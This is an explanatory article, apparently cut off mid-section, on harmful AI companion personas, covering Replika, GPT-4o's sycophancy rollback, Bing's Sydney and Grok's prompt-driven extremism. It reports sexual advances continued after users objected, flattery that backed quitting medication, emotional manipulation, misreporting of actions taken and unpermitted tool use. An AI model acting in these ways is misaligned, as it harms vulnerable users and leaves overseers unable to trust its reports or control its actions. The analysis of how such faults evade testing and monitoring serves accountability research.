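# When an AI companion's persona turns harmful: how companies fix it, what they disclose and who answers for it

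## What is a persona failure, and where in the product does it come from?

Companion AI is any AI system that people use for company, friendship or romance, whether or not its maker sold it for that. Replika, an app that the company Luka launched in 2017, is among the best known, and its users have posted tens of thousands of screenshots of their chats on Reddit. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one such exchange, reworded to protect the user. Replika wrote, as a stage direction, that it was grabbing the user by the hair and kissing them. When the user typed "STOP", Replika asked whether it should stop, and the user had to type the word again.

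One reply like that could be chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random. A persona is a pattern of tone, values and attitudes that stays stable across many replies, whether or not it has a name. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) emphasises values, since a person can write formally at work and casually to friends and still be the same character. A persona failure is a recurring pattern of harmful or unintended behaviour in that character.

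A formula in *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes the difference exact. Take a trait $p$, say flirtatiousness, and a score $s_p(x, y)$ for how strongly the reply $y$ to a message $x$ shows it. A model with parameters $\theta$, running under standing instructions $c$, produces each possible reply with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$. Its expression of the trait is the average score over those replies:

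$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\,[s_p(x, y)]$$

In a persona failure, the average score for a harmful trait is high across many different messages, whereas a single bad reply is one $y$ with a high score. The average also depends on $c$, so the same model can look harmless under one set of instructions and harmful under another.

Replika once told a user that the French Open was a golf tournament, which is a factual error that shows no attitude towards anybody. Its repeated hints that it had a body are harder to classify because they are false but also part of how the character presents itself. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get past a model's limits, whereas the user in the exchange above was trying to stop the behaviour. The distinction is less clear when people test a chatbot for fun. Members of the Replika forum made a game of handing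 it virtual guns and knives to see what it would do, and Zhang and colleagues count the violent results as harmful behaviour, along with the unprovoked insults.

### The layers that make a persona

What the user meets as one character comes out of several layers, and different people control them.

In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a model can only do this well by learning to simulate the people and characters in those documents, much as a novelist would. On their account, it learns to simulate cruel and fawning characters as well as helpful ones. All three work at Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude.

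Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for when this happens in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose makers published its intermediate versions. They had the model write as a character with a given trait and as one without it, recorded its average internal activations in each case ($\bar{h}^+$ and $\bar{h}^-$), and subtracted the second from the first to get a direction, $v = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-$. Adding a scaled copy of $v$ to the activations while the model writes makes the trait stronger. A working direction for "evil" existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from very early versions still pushed the finished chat model towards the trait. Both models in the study are small, and the researchers altered their activations artificially, so the result shows that the capacity survives later training, but not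 that the trait would appear without that intervention.

A pretraining fault seems to be an unwanted character that the model has learned and that another layer can bring out. The base model's maker controls pretraining, and for a companion app that maker is often another company. Replika, for example, ran on OpenAI's GPT-2 from March 2020 and on GPT-3 from June 2020 until about January 2021, according to the history reconstructed in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025).

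In post-training, the developer narrows this cast to a single assistant using reward signals, which are scores that make the developer's preferred replies more likely. In OLMo-3, the evil and sycophantic traits weakened mainly at the stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Marks and colleagues think of each training example as evidence about what sort of character would answer like that. Their best support comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to slip insecure code into its answers to simple programming tasks. The model then expressed wishes to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. This wider change did not appear when the users in the same training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

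Faults introduced in post-training tend to spread to subjects that the training never covered. A familiar example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with and flattering the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. If raters or users reward agreeable answers, the model may become agreeable about everything, including the user's anger and impulsive plans. Whoever does the post-training controls this layer. OpenAI does it for ChatGPT, and Luka did it for its in-house version of GPT-2, which it tuned on user feedback.

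The system prompt is much easier to change than the model itself. It is a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the company places before every conversation. Lawfare, a site on law and security, describes how AI labs use it to set a model's tone and purposes. A faulty edit can change the character for every user on the same day without changing the underlying model, and undoing the edit may be enough to fix the problem. The company running the product controls the prompt even when it rents its model and cannot change the training.

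Memory differs from one user to the next. The product stores facts and past exchanges and feeds some of them, or text it retrieves from elsewhere, into the model with each new message. The companion may forget something it should know. One reviewer had told Replika that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, but on the second day it tried to talk dirty. The companion may also remember too much, and Zhang and colleagues worry that long-term memory reinforces bad patterns over time. The company designs the memory system, but the user supplies most of its contents. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that some designs also let the user edit the companion's memories or reset it to an earlier state. A tester with a fresh account would probably miss a memory fault.

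Some platforms also let users write characters for other users to talk to. Character.AI has offered one named "possessive boyfriend". *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word persona for a stable, recognisable profile, which excludes most roles in a passing game. A published character with a fixed description seems to qualify, since everyone who opens it meets roughly the same character. Its author controls the description, and the platform decides whether to host the character and which users may open it.

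The output filter comes last. It checks each reply before the user sees it, and only the company controls it. Filters sometimes block too little and sometimes too much. Reviewers described explicit advances from Replika that nothing stopped, while a crude keyword check for premium content kept at least one reviewer from raising a personal problem that was "somewhat sexual".

Outsiders often find it hard to tell which layer is at fault. One reviewer chose the "brother" setting so that Replika would not flirt, but it flirted anyway. The setting may never have reached the model, or the training may have overridden it, and the user would see the same behavior in both cases.

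### Unintended, allowed or requested

Knowing which layer a behaviour came from does not settle whether anybody chose it. Some behaviour is unintended. OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and fuelled their anger "in ways that were not intended". Anthropic cites the brief period when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and concedes that shaping a model's character is still "more of an art than a science". In other cases, the company's own rules allowed the behaviour. Knox and colleagues cite a press report that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots permitted "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. Users asked for some behaviour themselves, such as erotic role-play, which was a paid feature of Replika for adults and one of its most popular.

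The company's duties depend on where the behaviour came from. If nobody intended it, the company has to find the cause, remove it, show that the behaviour doesn't return, and inform people. If the company's rules allowed it, nothing malfunctioned, and a repaired model under the same rule could do the same thing again. The company then has to change the rule and explain why it had the old one. Calling such a case a bug would mislead users about what they most need to know, which is that the rules allowed the behaviour.

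Even when a user asks for a behavior, the company is still responsible for setting limits on it. One reviewer paid for the "romantic partner" setting and then complained that Replika assaulted them in role-play, which went far beyond what they had agreed to. Children cannot agree to sexual role-play. Knox and colleagues argue that a request may also conflict with what the same person wants on reflection, and they compare granting it to handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit.

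Outsiders can only sort cases this way if they know what the company meant its product to do. Anthropic says it publishes its "constitution", a document that sets out Claude's intended character, partly so that people can tell which behaviours are intended and which are not.

Replika shows how hard the sorting is without such a document. Afsaneh Razi, who co-wrote the harassment study, said in Drexel University's press release *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* that the unwanted advances were not "an anomaly or a malfunction" and probably came from training on users' conversations without screening out the harmful ones. She inferred this from app-store reviews, not from Luka's training data, but the insecure-code experiment suggests how it could happen. If some users request advances, and the company trains on those chats without marking that the advances were requested,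 the model may learn a character who makes advances to anyone. The behaviour would then be unintended, but it would result from the company's decision about what data to use and how.

Reviewers reported that Replika sent them a blurred sexual image and then offered a subscription to see it. This is harder to explain as an accident, because somebody built both the picture feature and the paywall, even if nobody meant them to reach a person who had asked for a friend.

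### Companion apps, and assistants that become companions

Zhang and colleagues distinguish dedicated companions, which use avatars, adjustable personalities and memory to build a lasting emotional bond, from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which mostly help with tasks. Knox and colleagues define a companion by its use, "regardless of its designer's intention". Their definition is better for deciding what a company owes, because users become attached to both kinds of product. Some users, for example, mourned GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT's main interface.

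The difference between a dedicated companion app and a general assistant still matters for what counts as a failure. When a user told Replika that their daughter was being bullied, it replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. From a coding assistant that would be a glitch, but Luka marketed Replika as "a companion who cares" and listed it under health and fitness, so the reply broke the promise it used to sell the app. A dedicated app also earns money from the relationship itself, through outfits and paid relationship tiers. The maker of a general assistant has less of that financial incentive, but it may also have done less to test how months of intimate talk affect the persona or the user.

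Knox and colleagues have drawn up the broadest list of potentially harmful traits in AI companions, eighteen in all. They analyse four in detail: relationships with no natural end, the risk that the company discontinues the product, high attachment anxiety, and a tendency to make people protective of the AI. Harm here means leaving someone worse off than they would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. The paper links the traits to eight causes, among them commercial incentives and training that optimises for engagement, and to harms such as reduced autonomy. It presents these causal links as hypotheses, and some of its examples come from science fiction.

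Only part of the list concerns personas. Companions can be copied or discontinued because they are software, but attachment anxiety is a persona trait. The best-known case of it came from a general chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, which in 2023 told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and was really in love with it.

### What Replika's users reported

Two studies quantify these behaviours in Replika. Their data end in March and October 2023, so neither can show how the app behaves now.

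Zhang and colleagues collected six years of posts from Replika's main Reddit forum and extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts by 10,149 users from the screenshots. Two researchers developed the categories by hand from a random sample of 2,000 excerpts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the rest. They found harmful behaviour in 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3%. The table gives the shares for the 10,314 instances in the final taxonomy.

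| Category | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3% by itself), antisocial acts, physical aggression |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| Mis- and disinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudice |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging either, or making light of it |
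| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claims or hints of spying on the user |

The 29.3% is a share of what people chose to post, and people post what startles them, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations went wrong. The hand-coded sample also had a lower rate, 454 of 2,000 (22.7%), so GPT-4o may have flagged harm more readily than the researchers did.

They also classify the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part in it or only encouraged it. They call Replika a perpetrator when it started the behaviour and carried it out, as when it told a user "You're a failure". They call it an instigator when it drew the user in, for instance by entering a role-play scene with beer and cocaine. It was a facilitator when it offered to help a user who had raised the idea of drinking heavily, and an enabler when it answered with enthusiasm after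 a user wrote of jumping off a tall building.

Zhang and colleagues hold developers most directly responsible when the AI is a perpetrator. When it is an instigator, responsibility depends on the developers' design choices, and when it is a facilitator or enabler, on the safeguards the company failed to build. These roles fit the split between requested and unrequested behaviour fairly well, and they also show why a company can still be responsible when the user started the conversation.

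Namvarpour and colleagues started with 154,315 English reviews on the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped the very short and very long ones, kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment, and used GPT-3.5 to pick out complaints of sexual harassment. It flagged 1,040. The researchers read all of these and removed 240 false positives, leaving 800. They did not read the roughly 34,000 reviews that the model did not flag, so 800 is more likely too low than too high.

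Of the 800 reviews, 22.1% described advances that continued after the user objected, 13.2% described unwanted exchanges of photos, and 11.6% described sexual or romantic overtures that led to a sales offer. Another 39.6% gave too little detail to classify. The writers of 21 reviews said they were minors. The university's press release wrongly gives the first figure as "22% of users", when it is a share of the complaints. Harassment complaints made up at most 2.97% of all reviews in any month.

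That peak seems to have come in December 2022, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. The paper gives the date as December 2023, but its data end before then. Complaints fell after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023. The timing suggests that product decisions drove much of the behaviour, but timing alone can't distinguish the effect of the new features from that of model changes or of press coverage that may have prompted people to complain.

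In 85 of the reviews, users had already tried the controls Luka gave them. They had downvoted replies, typed "stop", or picked a relationship setting that ruled out romance, but the advances continued. Some pleaded with the developers in their reviews.

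## How do companies find out, and why is it often late?

Replika's reviewers complained on a public app store, but most evidence of a persona failure is in private conversations, usage figures and internal test results. Outsiders see these only if the company publishes them or its staff talk. Both happened with GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of how it came to release a version that flattered its users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

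### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, gives the fullest chronology. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night, 27 April, they changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they started a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

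According to OpenAI, the faulty version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user wrote on Reddit that it had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, but neither post gives the number who received the update.

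OpenAI suspects that the fault came from a combination of changes. The company trains on several weighted reward signals at once, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A simplified version of the sum shows why that could matter. Let the total score of a reply $y$ be

$$R(y) = r_{\text{main}}(y) + w \, r_{\text{thumbs}}(y)$$

where $w$ is the weight of the new signal. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply wins as soon as $w$ exceeds 0.4. At a weight of 0.3 the honest reply is still ahead, but a second change that adds another 0.3 in the same direction reverses the order. The numbers are invented, and the real system combines many more signals. They do fit OpenAI's account, in which each change looked beneficial by itself and together they weakened the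 main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI says memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so in general. It calls its account an "early assessment". Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs-up signal is still only the most likely cause.

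### Why testing did not stop it

OpenAI's four kinds of checks included offline evaluations, an A/B test and safety evaluations. The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, had good results. The A/B test gave the new version to a small share of users and compared them with everybody else, and those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022.

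In the fourth check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it feels. Some of them said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company chose to trust the numbers over their impression. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's account, considers this the biggest mistake.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. If it did reach the people who made the decision, they had a specific warning, and "blind spot",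 OpenAI's term for the gap in its metrics, is too kind a description of what they decided.

Four employees also said that one candidate version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team. The higher return rate that favored releasing HH may therefore have partly reflected the fault.

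The rollback did not end the problem either. OpenAI returned to a late-March version, known internally as GG, and called its responses "more balanced". But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. They report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had made the model better at mathematics, science and coding.

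### A slow harm in private conversations

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one reply when they read it. Someone told they are right to cut off their family may click it and, a month later, regret having cut them off, but no button lets them link that regret to the reply. In its first post, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

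There is experimental evidence that people prefer chatbot replies that are worse for them. Tom's Guide, in *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, summarises a Stanford study that *Science* published in March 2026. The researchers put personal dilemmas to 11 models, which sided with the user 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right. A company that asks such users which version they like better will tend to pick the more harmful one, and a larger sample will only make the company more confident in that choice.

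Counting how often people return has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Loneliness may cause heavy use as much as result from it, so the finding does not show that ChatGPT harmed them. Still, a company cannot treat a rise in daily use as good news until it has checked who is returning and why.

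Rare harms are also hard to detect in a small trial. After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to about 560,000 people. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If a new version raised the rate by half, the expected number would be ten or eleven, a difference that chance could easily produce. A trial lasting several days would miss anyone who took several weeks to develop these signs.

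Each user sees only their own chats. Journalists and researchers see what people choose to show them, such as the screenshots on Replika's forum. Only the company has enough conversations to tell a pattern from an isolated case. But in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

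The first hints came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a burst of e-mails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the e-mails and asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the behaviour "on our radar". The e-mails were enthusiastic, so a system that counts complaints would have recorded them as praise.

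OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. This intrudes on users' privacy, because people tell a companion things they would not want an employee to read. A company can reduce the intrusion by having software count warning signs and by limiting human review to small samples with the names removed. But it probably cannot find a pattern that develops slowly without analysing conversations in some way.

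### What became of the promise to block launches

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said that for future launches it would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It also committed to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Outsiders can only partly check whether OpenAI does this, because it could hold back a version over its personality without announcing it.

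OpenAI has added tests. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new evaluation sets. The system card for GPT-5.1, the technical report that accompanied that model, says that the standard review before release now covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, as well as unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Testing is necessary, but it doesn't determine what happens when the result is bad.

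OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm than its predecessor, by a statistically significant margin, in a test of long conversations. The test simulates a difficult user, whose messages each depend on what the model has just said, and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in experiments with live users, and that it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

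This is uncomfortably similar to April 2025, when OpenAI gave reassuring data from users more weight than a warning from another source. This time the live data concerned harmful responses rather than whether people liked the model, the test was deliberately hard, and OpenAI published the poor result. But the promise was about exactly this kind of conflict, and the company still chose to launch. It doesn't say how large the live experiments were, so nobody outside can judge whether they would have detected a change in something as rare as a conversation about self-harm.

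The clearest sign that a behavioural test can stop a release came on 28 September, when Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Journal's article, which Mint also ran as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had or hadn't taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

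Deception is on the list from May 2025, so the decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but it is only weak evidence about how the company would handle companions. The faults were in a system that carries out tasks by itself, and they surfaced after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI was under much more pressure to stop than it would be over a chatbot that agrees too readily. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI would give up a popular model because of how it responds to lonely or unstable users.

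A smaller release a month later suggests the opposite. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on the company's mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new score. If the older score was about as uncertain, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Hallucination is also on the May 2025 list of problems that OpenAI promised to consider as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI may have weighed these losses and accepted them. The promise allows this because it only requires the company to consider such problems, so without published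 limits OpenAI can launch almost anything and still keep it.

OpenAI has more visibly kept another promise from the same post, which was to explain even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The release notes from OpenAI (2026) describe a change to the response style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, and the October update to Luna has its own entry. The specialist site Mixed, which Infobae cites, pointed out that the Luna entry contains no sample conversations and no comparison to show that flattery has decreased.

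### What happens when users complain

If internal tests miss a fault, users are the next to notice. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 users about that experience in November 2025, by video, phone or Discord. They recruited adults with sustained experience of an AI companion from eight Reddit communities and did not pay them. The participants had used their companions for between four months and five years, on products that included Replika, Nomi.AI, Kindroid, Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Two researchers coded the transcripts and discussed their disagreements.

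One participant had used a companion on Nomi.AI mainly to work through emotions. After a couple of weeks, it developed a sexual fetish that the participant hadn't asked for. They tried support and every remedy they could find on Reddit, and after two or three weeks they deleted the companion. The participant said that when people raised such problems on companion forums, the lead developer would tell them they must have said something the AI picked up on, or ask whether they were sure they hadn't wanted it. The participant also said that critical posts disappeared and that the company blocked people who were only asking questions.

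Other participants told similar stories. A Replika moderator sent one a "wall of legalese" and suggested that they had probably attempted a jailbreak. Another left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with anyone who posted about legitimate problems. A third had filed a formal disability complaint against OpenAI and heard nothing for over a month.

Eom and colleagues summarise these responses as deflection, blame or silence, and describe an "accountability vacuum". That phrase is too strong for the evidence, since they report that only "a few participants" described such treatment. They relied on participants' accounts and did not set out to verify them. They recruited from communities of people who were still attached to their companions, so those who left after serious harm are mostly missing, and the number of complaints that companies handled well is unknown. The interviews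 show that such responses occur on more than one platform, but not how common they are.

Developers who reply that the user must have started it are sometimes right. But the company can inspect the system prompt, the retrieved memories and other people's chats, and the user can't. A developer who gives this answer without checking the records misses the easiest chance to find out whether the product is at fault. The interviews, along with the 85 Replika reviewers whose downvotes and settings changed nothing, suggest that some companies received early warnings but had no working way to use them.

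Complaints are hard to interpret, even for a company that takes them seriously. In the disability complaint to OpenAI, the participant objected to a safety system, not a harmful persona. The system had changed ChatGPT's tone when they expressed a feeling, which felt to them like a punishment. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 with a less validating manner, some users said they had lost a friend. Complaints may therefore increase when a persona becomes safer, so companies need to read them as well as count them.

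### When does a company know?

How late a response is depends on which date counts as finding out. A company that counts from the day it confirmed a pattern will nearly always look prompt. OpenAI made its first repair about two days after the full release of the version called HH, but staff had voiced doubts about it before release, and e-mails about earlier versions dated from March.

A first complaint rarely proves much, because among hundreds of millions of users, some will have strange conversations with any model and some reports will be mistaken. But a specific and credible complaint gives the company a reason to investigate. It also establishes when the company was told, which is why a complaint e-mail like the one Kentucky cites can matter later. The company then needs to check the records and try to reproduce the behaviour, since it does not yet know enough to warn everybody.

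An internal flag carries more weight because the staff who tested HH could compare it with earlier versions and knew what the company wanted from the model. Their doubts did not prove that users would come to harm, but they made OpenAI aware of a risk it had chosen not to measure. That was enough to justify a delay, since waiting a week for a proper sycophancy test would have been a minor setback compared with what followed.

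The natural time to fix a fault and tell people about it is when the company confirms a pattern, but the company controls when that happens. If nobody searches the conversations, the company can truthfully say that it did not know. This defence is weak when its own staff had predicted the problem. In 2020, when Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A general warning like hers does not mean the company knew of a particular fault five years later, but it makes the failure to look for one harder to excuse.

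A company has usually had the means to know about the harm for some time before the press reports it. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Its reporters found these cases without access to the conversations that OpenAI stored. The count does not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises.

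OpenAI did not need to search for the fault in GG, the version it had just restored for everyone. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries are right that Altman's remark covered the March update, the company's chief executive had publicly acknowledged that fault.

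## What do companies do and say once the problem is public?

When users post screenshots of a persona failure, the company usually has to respond within days, before it fully understands the cause. Outsiders can judge the response by how soon the company acknowledged the problem, which layer of the product it changed, what cause it gave, whom it told, and whether anyone else could check its account. Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Character.AI each had to respond to such a failure between 2023 and 2025, and they changed very different parts of their products.

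### Microsoft shortens the conversation

In February 2023, Microsoft let selected testers in more than 169 countries try a chat version of its Bing search engine. Some of them encountered a persona that became known as "Sydney", which told Kevin Roose he was not happily married. According to Search Engine Land, the bad examples people shared ranged from gaslighting to accidental racism.

Microsoft gave its first official explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post published a little over a week after the launch. According to GeekWire, the post went up on a Wednesday night and Roose's column came out the next morning, so Microsoft had acknowledged a problem before the best-known example of it was public.

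Microsoft wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or people could provoke it into replies that were not "in line with our designed tone". It suggested this happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of people's messages. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

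That Friday, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation. Microsoft described no change to the model.

Anybody could verify the cap by counting turns, but the stated cause was harder to check. Suppose that each reply has the same small chance $q$ of going badly wrong, however long the chat has lasted. The chance of at least one bad reply in $n$ turns is

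$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ were 0.5%, an invented figure, the chance of at least one bad reply would be about 2.5% in a five-turn chat and 22% in a 50-turn chat. Long chats would therefore produce most of the alarming screenshots even if their length had no effect on the model, and a cap would still reduce the number of people who saw a bad reply. To show that length confused the model, Microsoft would have had to compare the rate of bad replies at, say, the fifth turn and the thirtieth. It had the data to do this, but its posts don't include the comparison.

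The following week, Microsoft attributed the limit to "a handful of cases", said that internal testing would not typically find such long chats, and reported that many users wanted them back. It then raised the limit to six turns per session and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative answers. By 8 March, the limits were ten turns per session and 120 per day (Digital Trends, 2023). A Microsoft executive credited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no figures.

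### xAI blames an employee, then old code

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly on the social network X, so outsiders can see its failures more easily than Bing's. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

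xAI posted its explanation the next night, according to Gizmodo. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X, which directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds xAI's admission that the edit had got round its existing review of prompt changes. The company reversed the edit. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a "24/7 monitoring team", as SpaceDaily reported.

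xAI was precise about the time of the edit but not about its content. According to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI disclosed neither the change nor the name of the person who made it. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but a chatbot can invent such things. The controversial replies also began to disappear from X. Deleting them spared new readers, but it left outsiders with less to examine.

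Without the text of the edit, nobody could test xAI's later claims about it. Grok had also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) initially noted that xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the edit, but xAI later blamed the edit. That explanation is plausible if the edit told the model to distrust mainstream accounts in general, but much less convincing if it concerned only South Africa. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, some users could apparently still trigger the rants with a nonsense request after the repair.

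It was also the second such episode that year. In February, an xAI engineer instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users on X discovered both edits before the company announced them.

The July failure was worse. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames, sometimes unprompted. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The full explanation came late on Friday 11 July, in a thread that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

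According to xAI, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July with an update to an "upstream code path", meaning code that acts before the model answers. The update restored deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. Staff ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see how the replies changed, and blamed three passages. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said the three passages together made Grok echo extremist posts in the same thread.

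This is a much better account than the one from May, because readers can see the offending words and how xAI found them. It is also consistent with Microsoft's report two years earlier that Bing copied people's tone, although Bing did so without being told to, while xAI had explicitly instructed its chatbot to do it.

The sixteen hours from 11 p.m. ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI says staff noticed the replies that morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours while they investigated. Only eight weeks earlier, xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring and stricter reviews. In its July thread, as Engadget reproduces it, xAI doesn't say whether anyone had reviewed the update.

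xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Meanwhile, Grok itself was telling users that the bug was fixed and that "MechaHitler" was a nightmare "we've exterminated". A user who asks the product whether it is safe again gets an answer from the same model that failed, which has no independent knowledge of the repair.

### Do xAI and Musk contradict each other?

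xAI described the faulty code as "independent of the underlying language model". Maginative (2025) reproduces a post by Musk that bears the same date as the thread, 12 July, and seems to disagree. Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing caricature and "mechahitler". He had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The next foundation model, he said, should be much better.

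The measure of a trait from the first section, $E_p(\theta; c, x)$, helps to separate the two claims, because it depends on both the model $\theta$ and its instructions $c$. Let $p$ be extremism. xAI's claim is that the instructions changed from $c_0$ to $c_1$ while the model stayed the same, and that this made extremism rise sharply:

$$E_p(\theta; c_1, x) \gg E_p(\theta; c_0, x)$$

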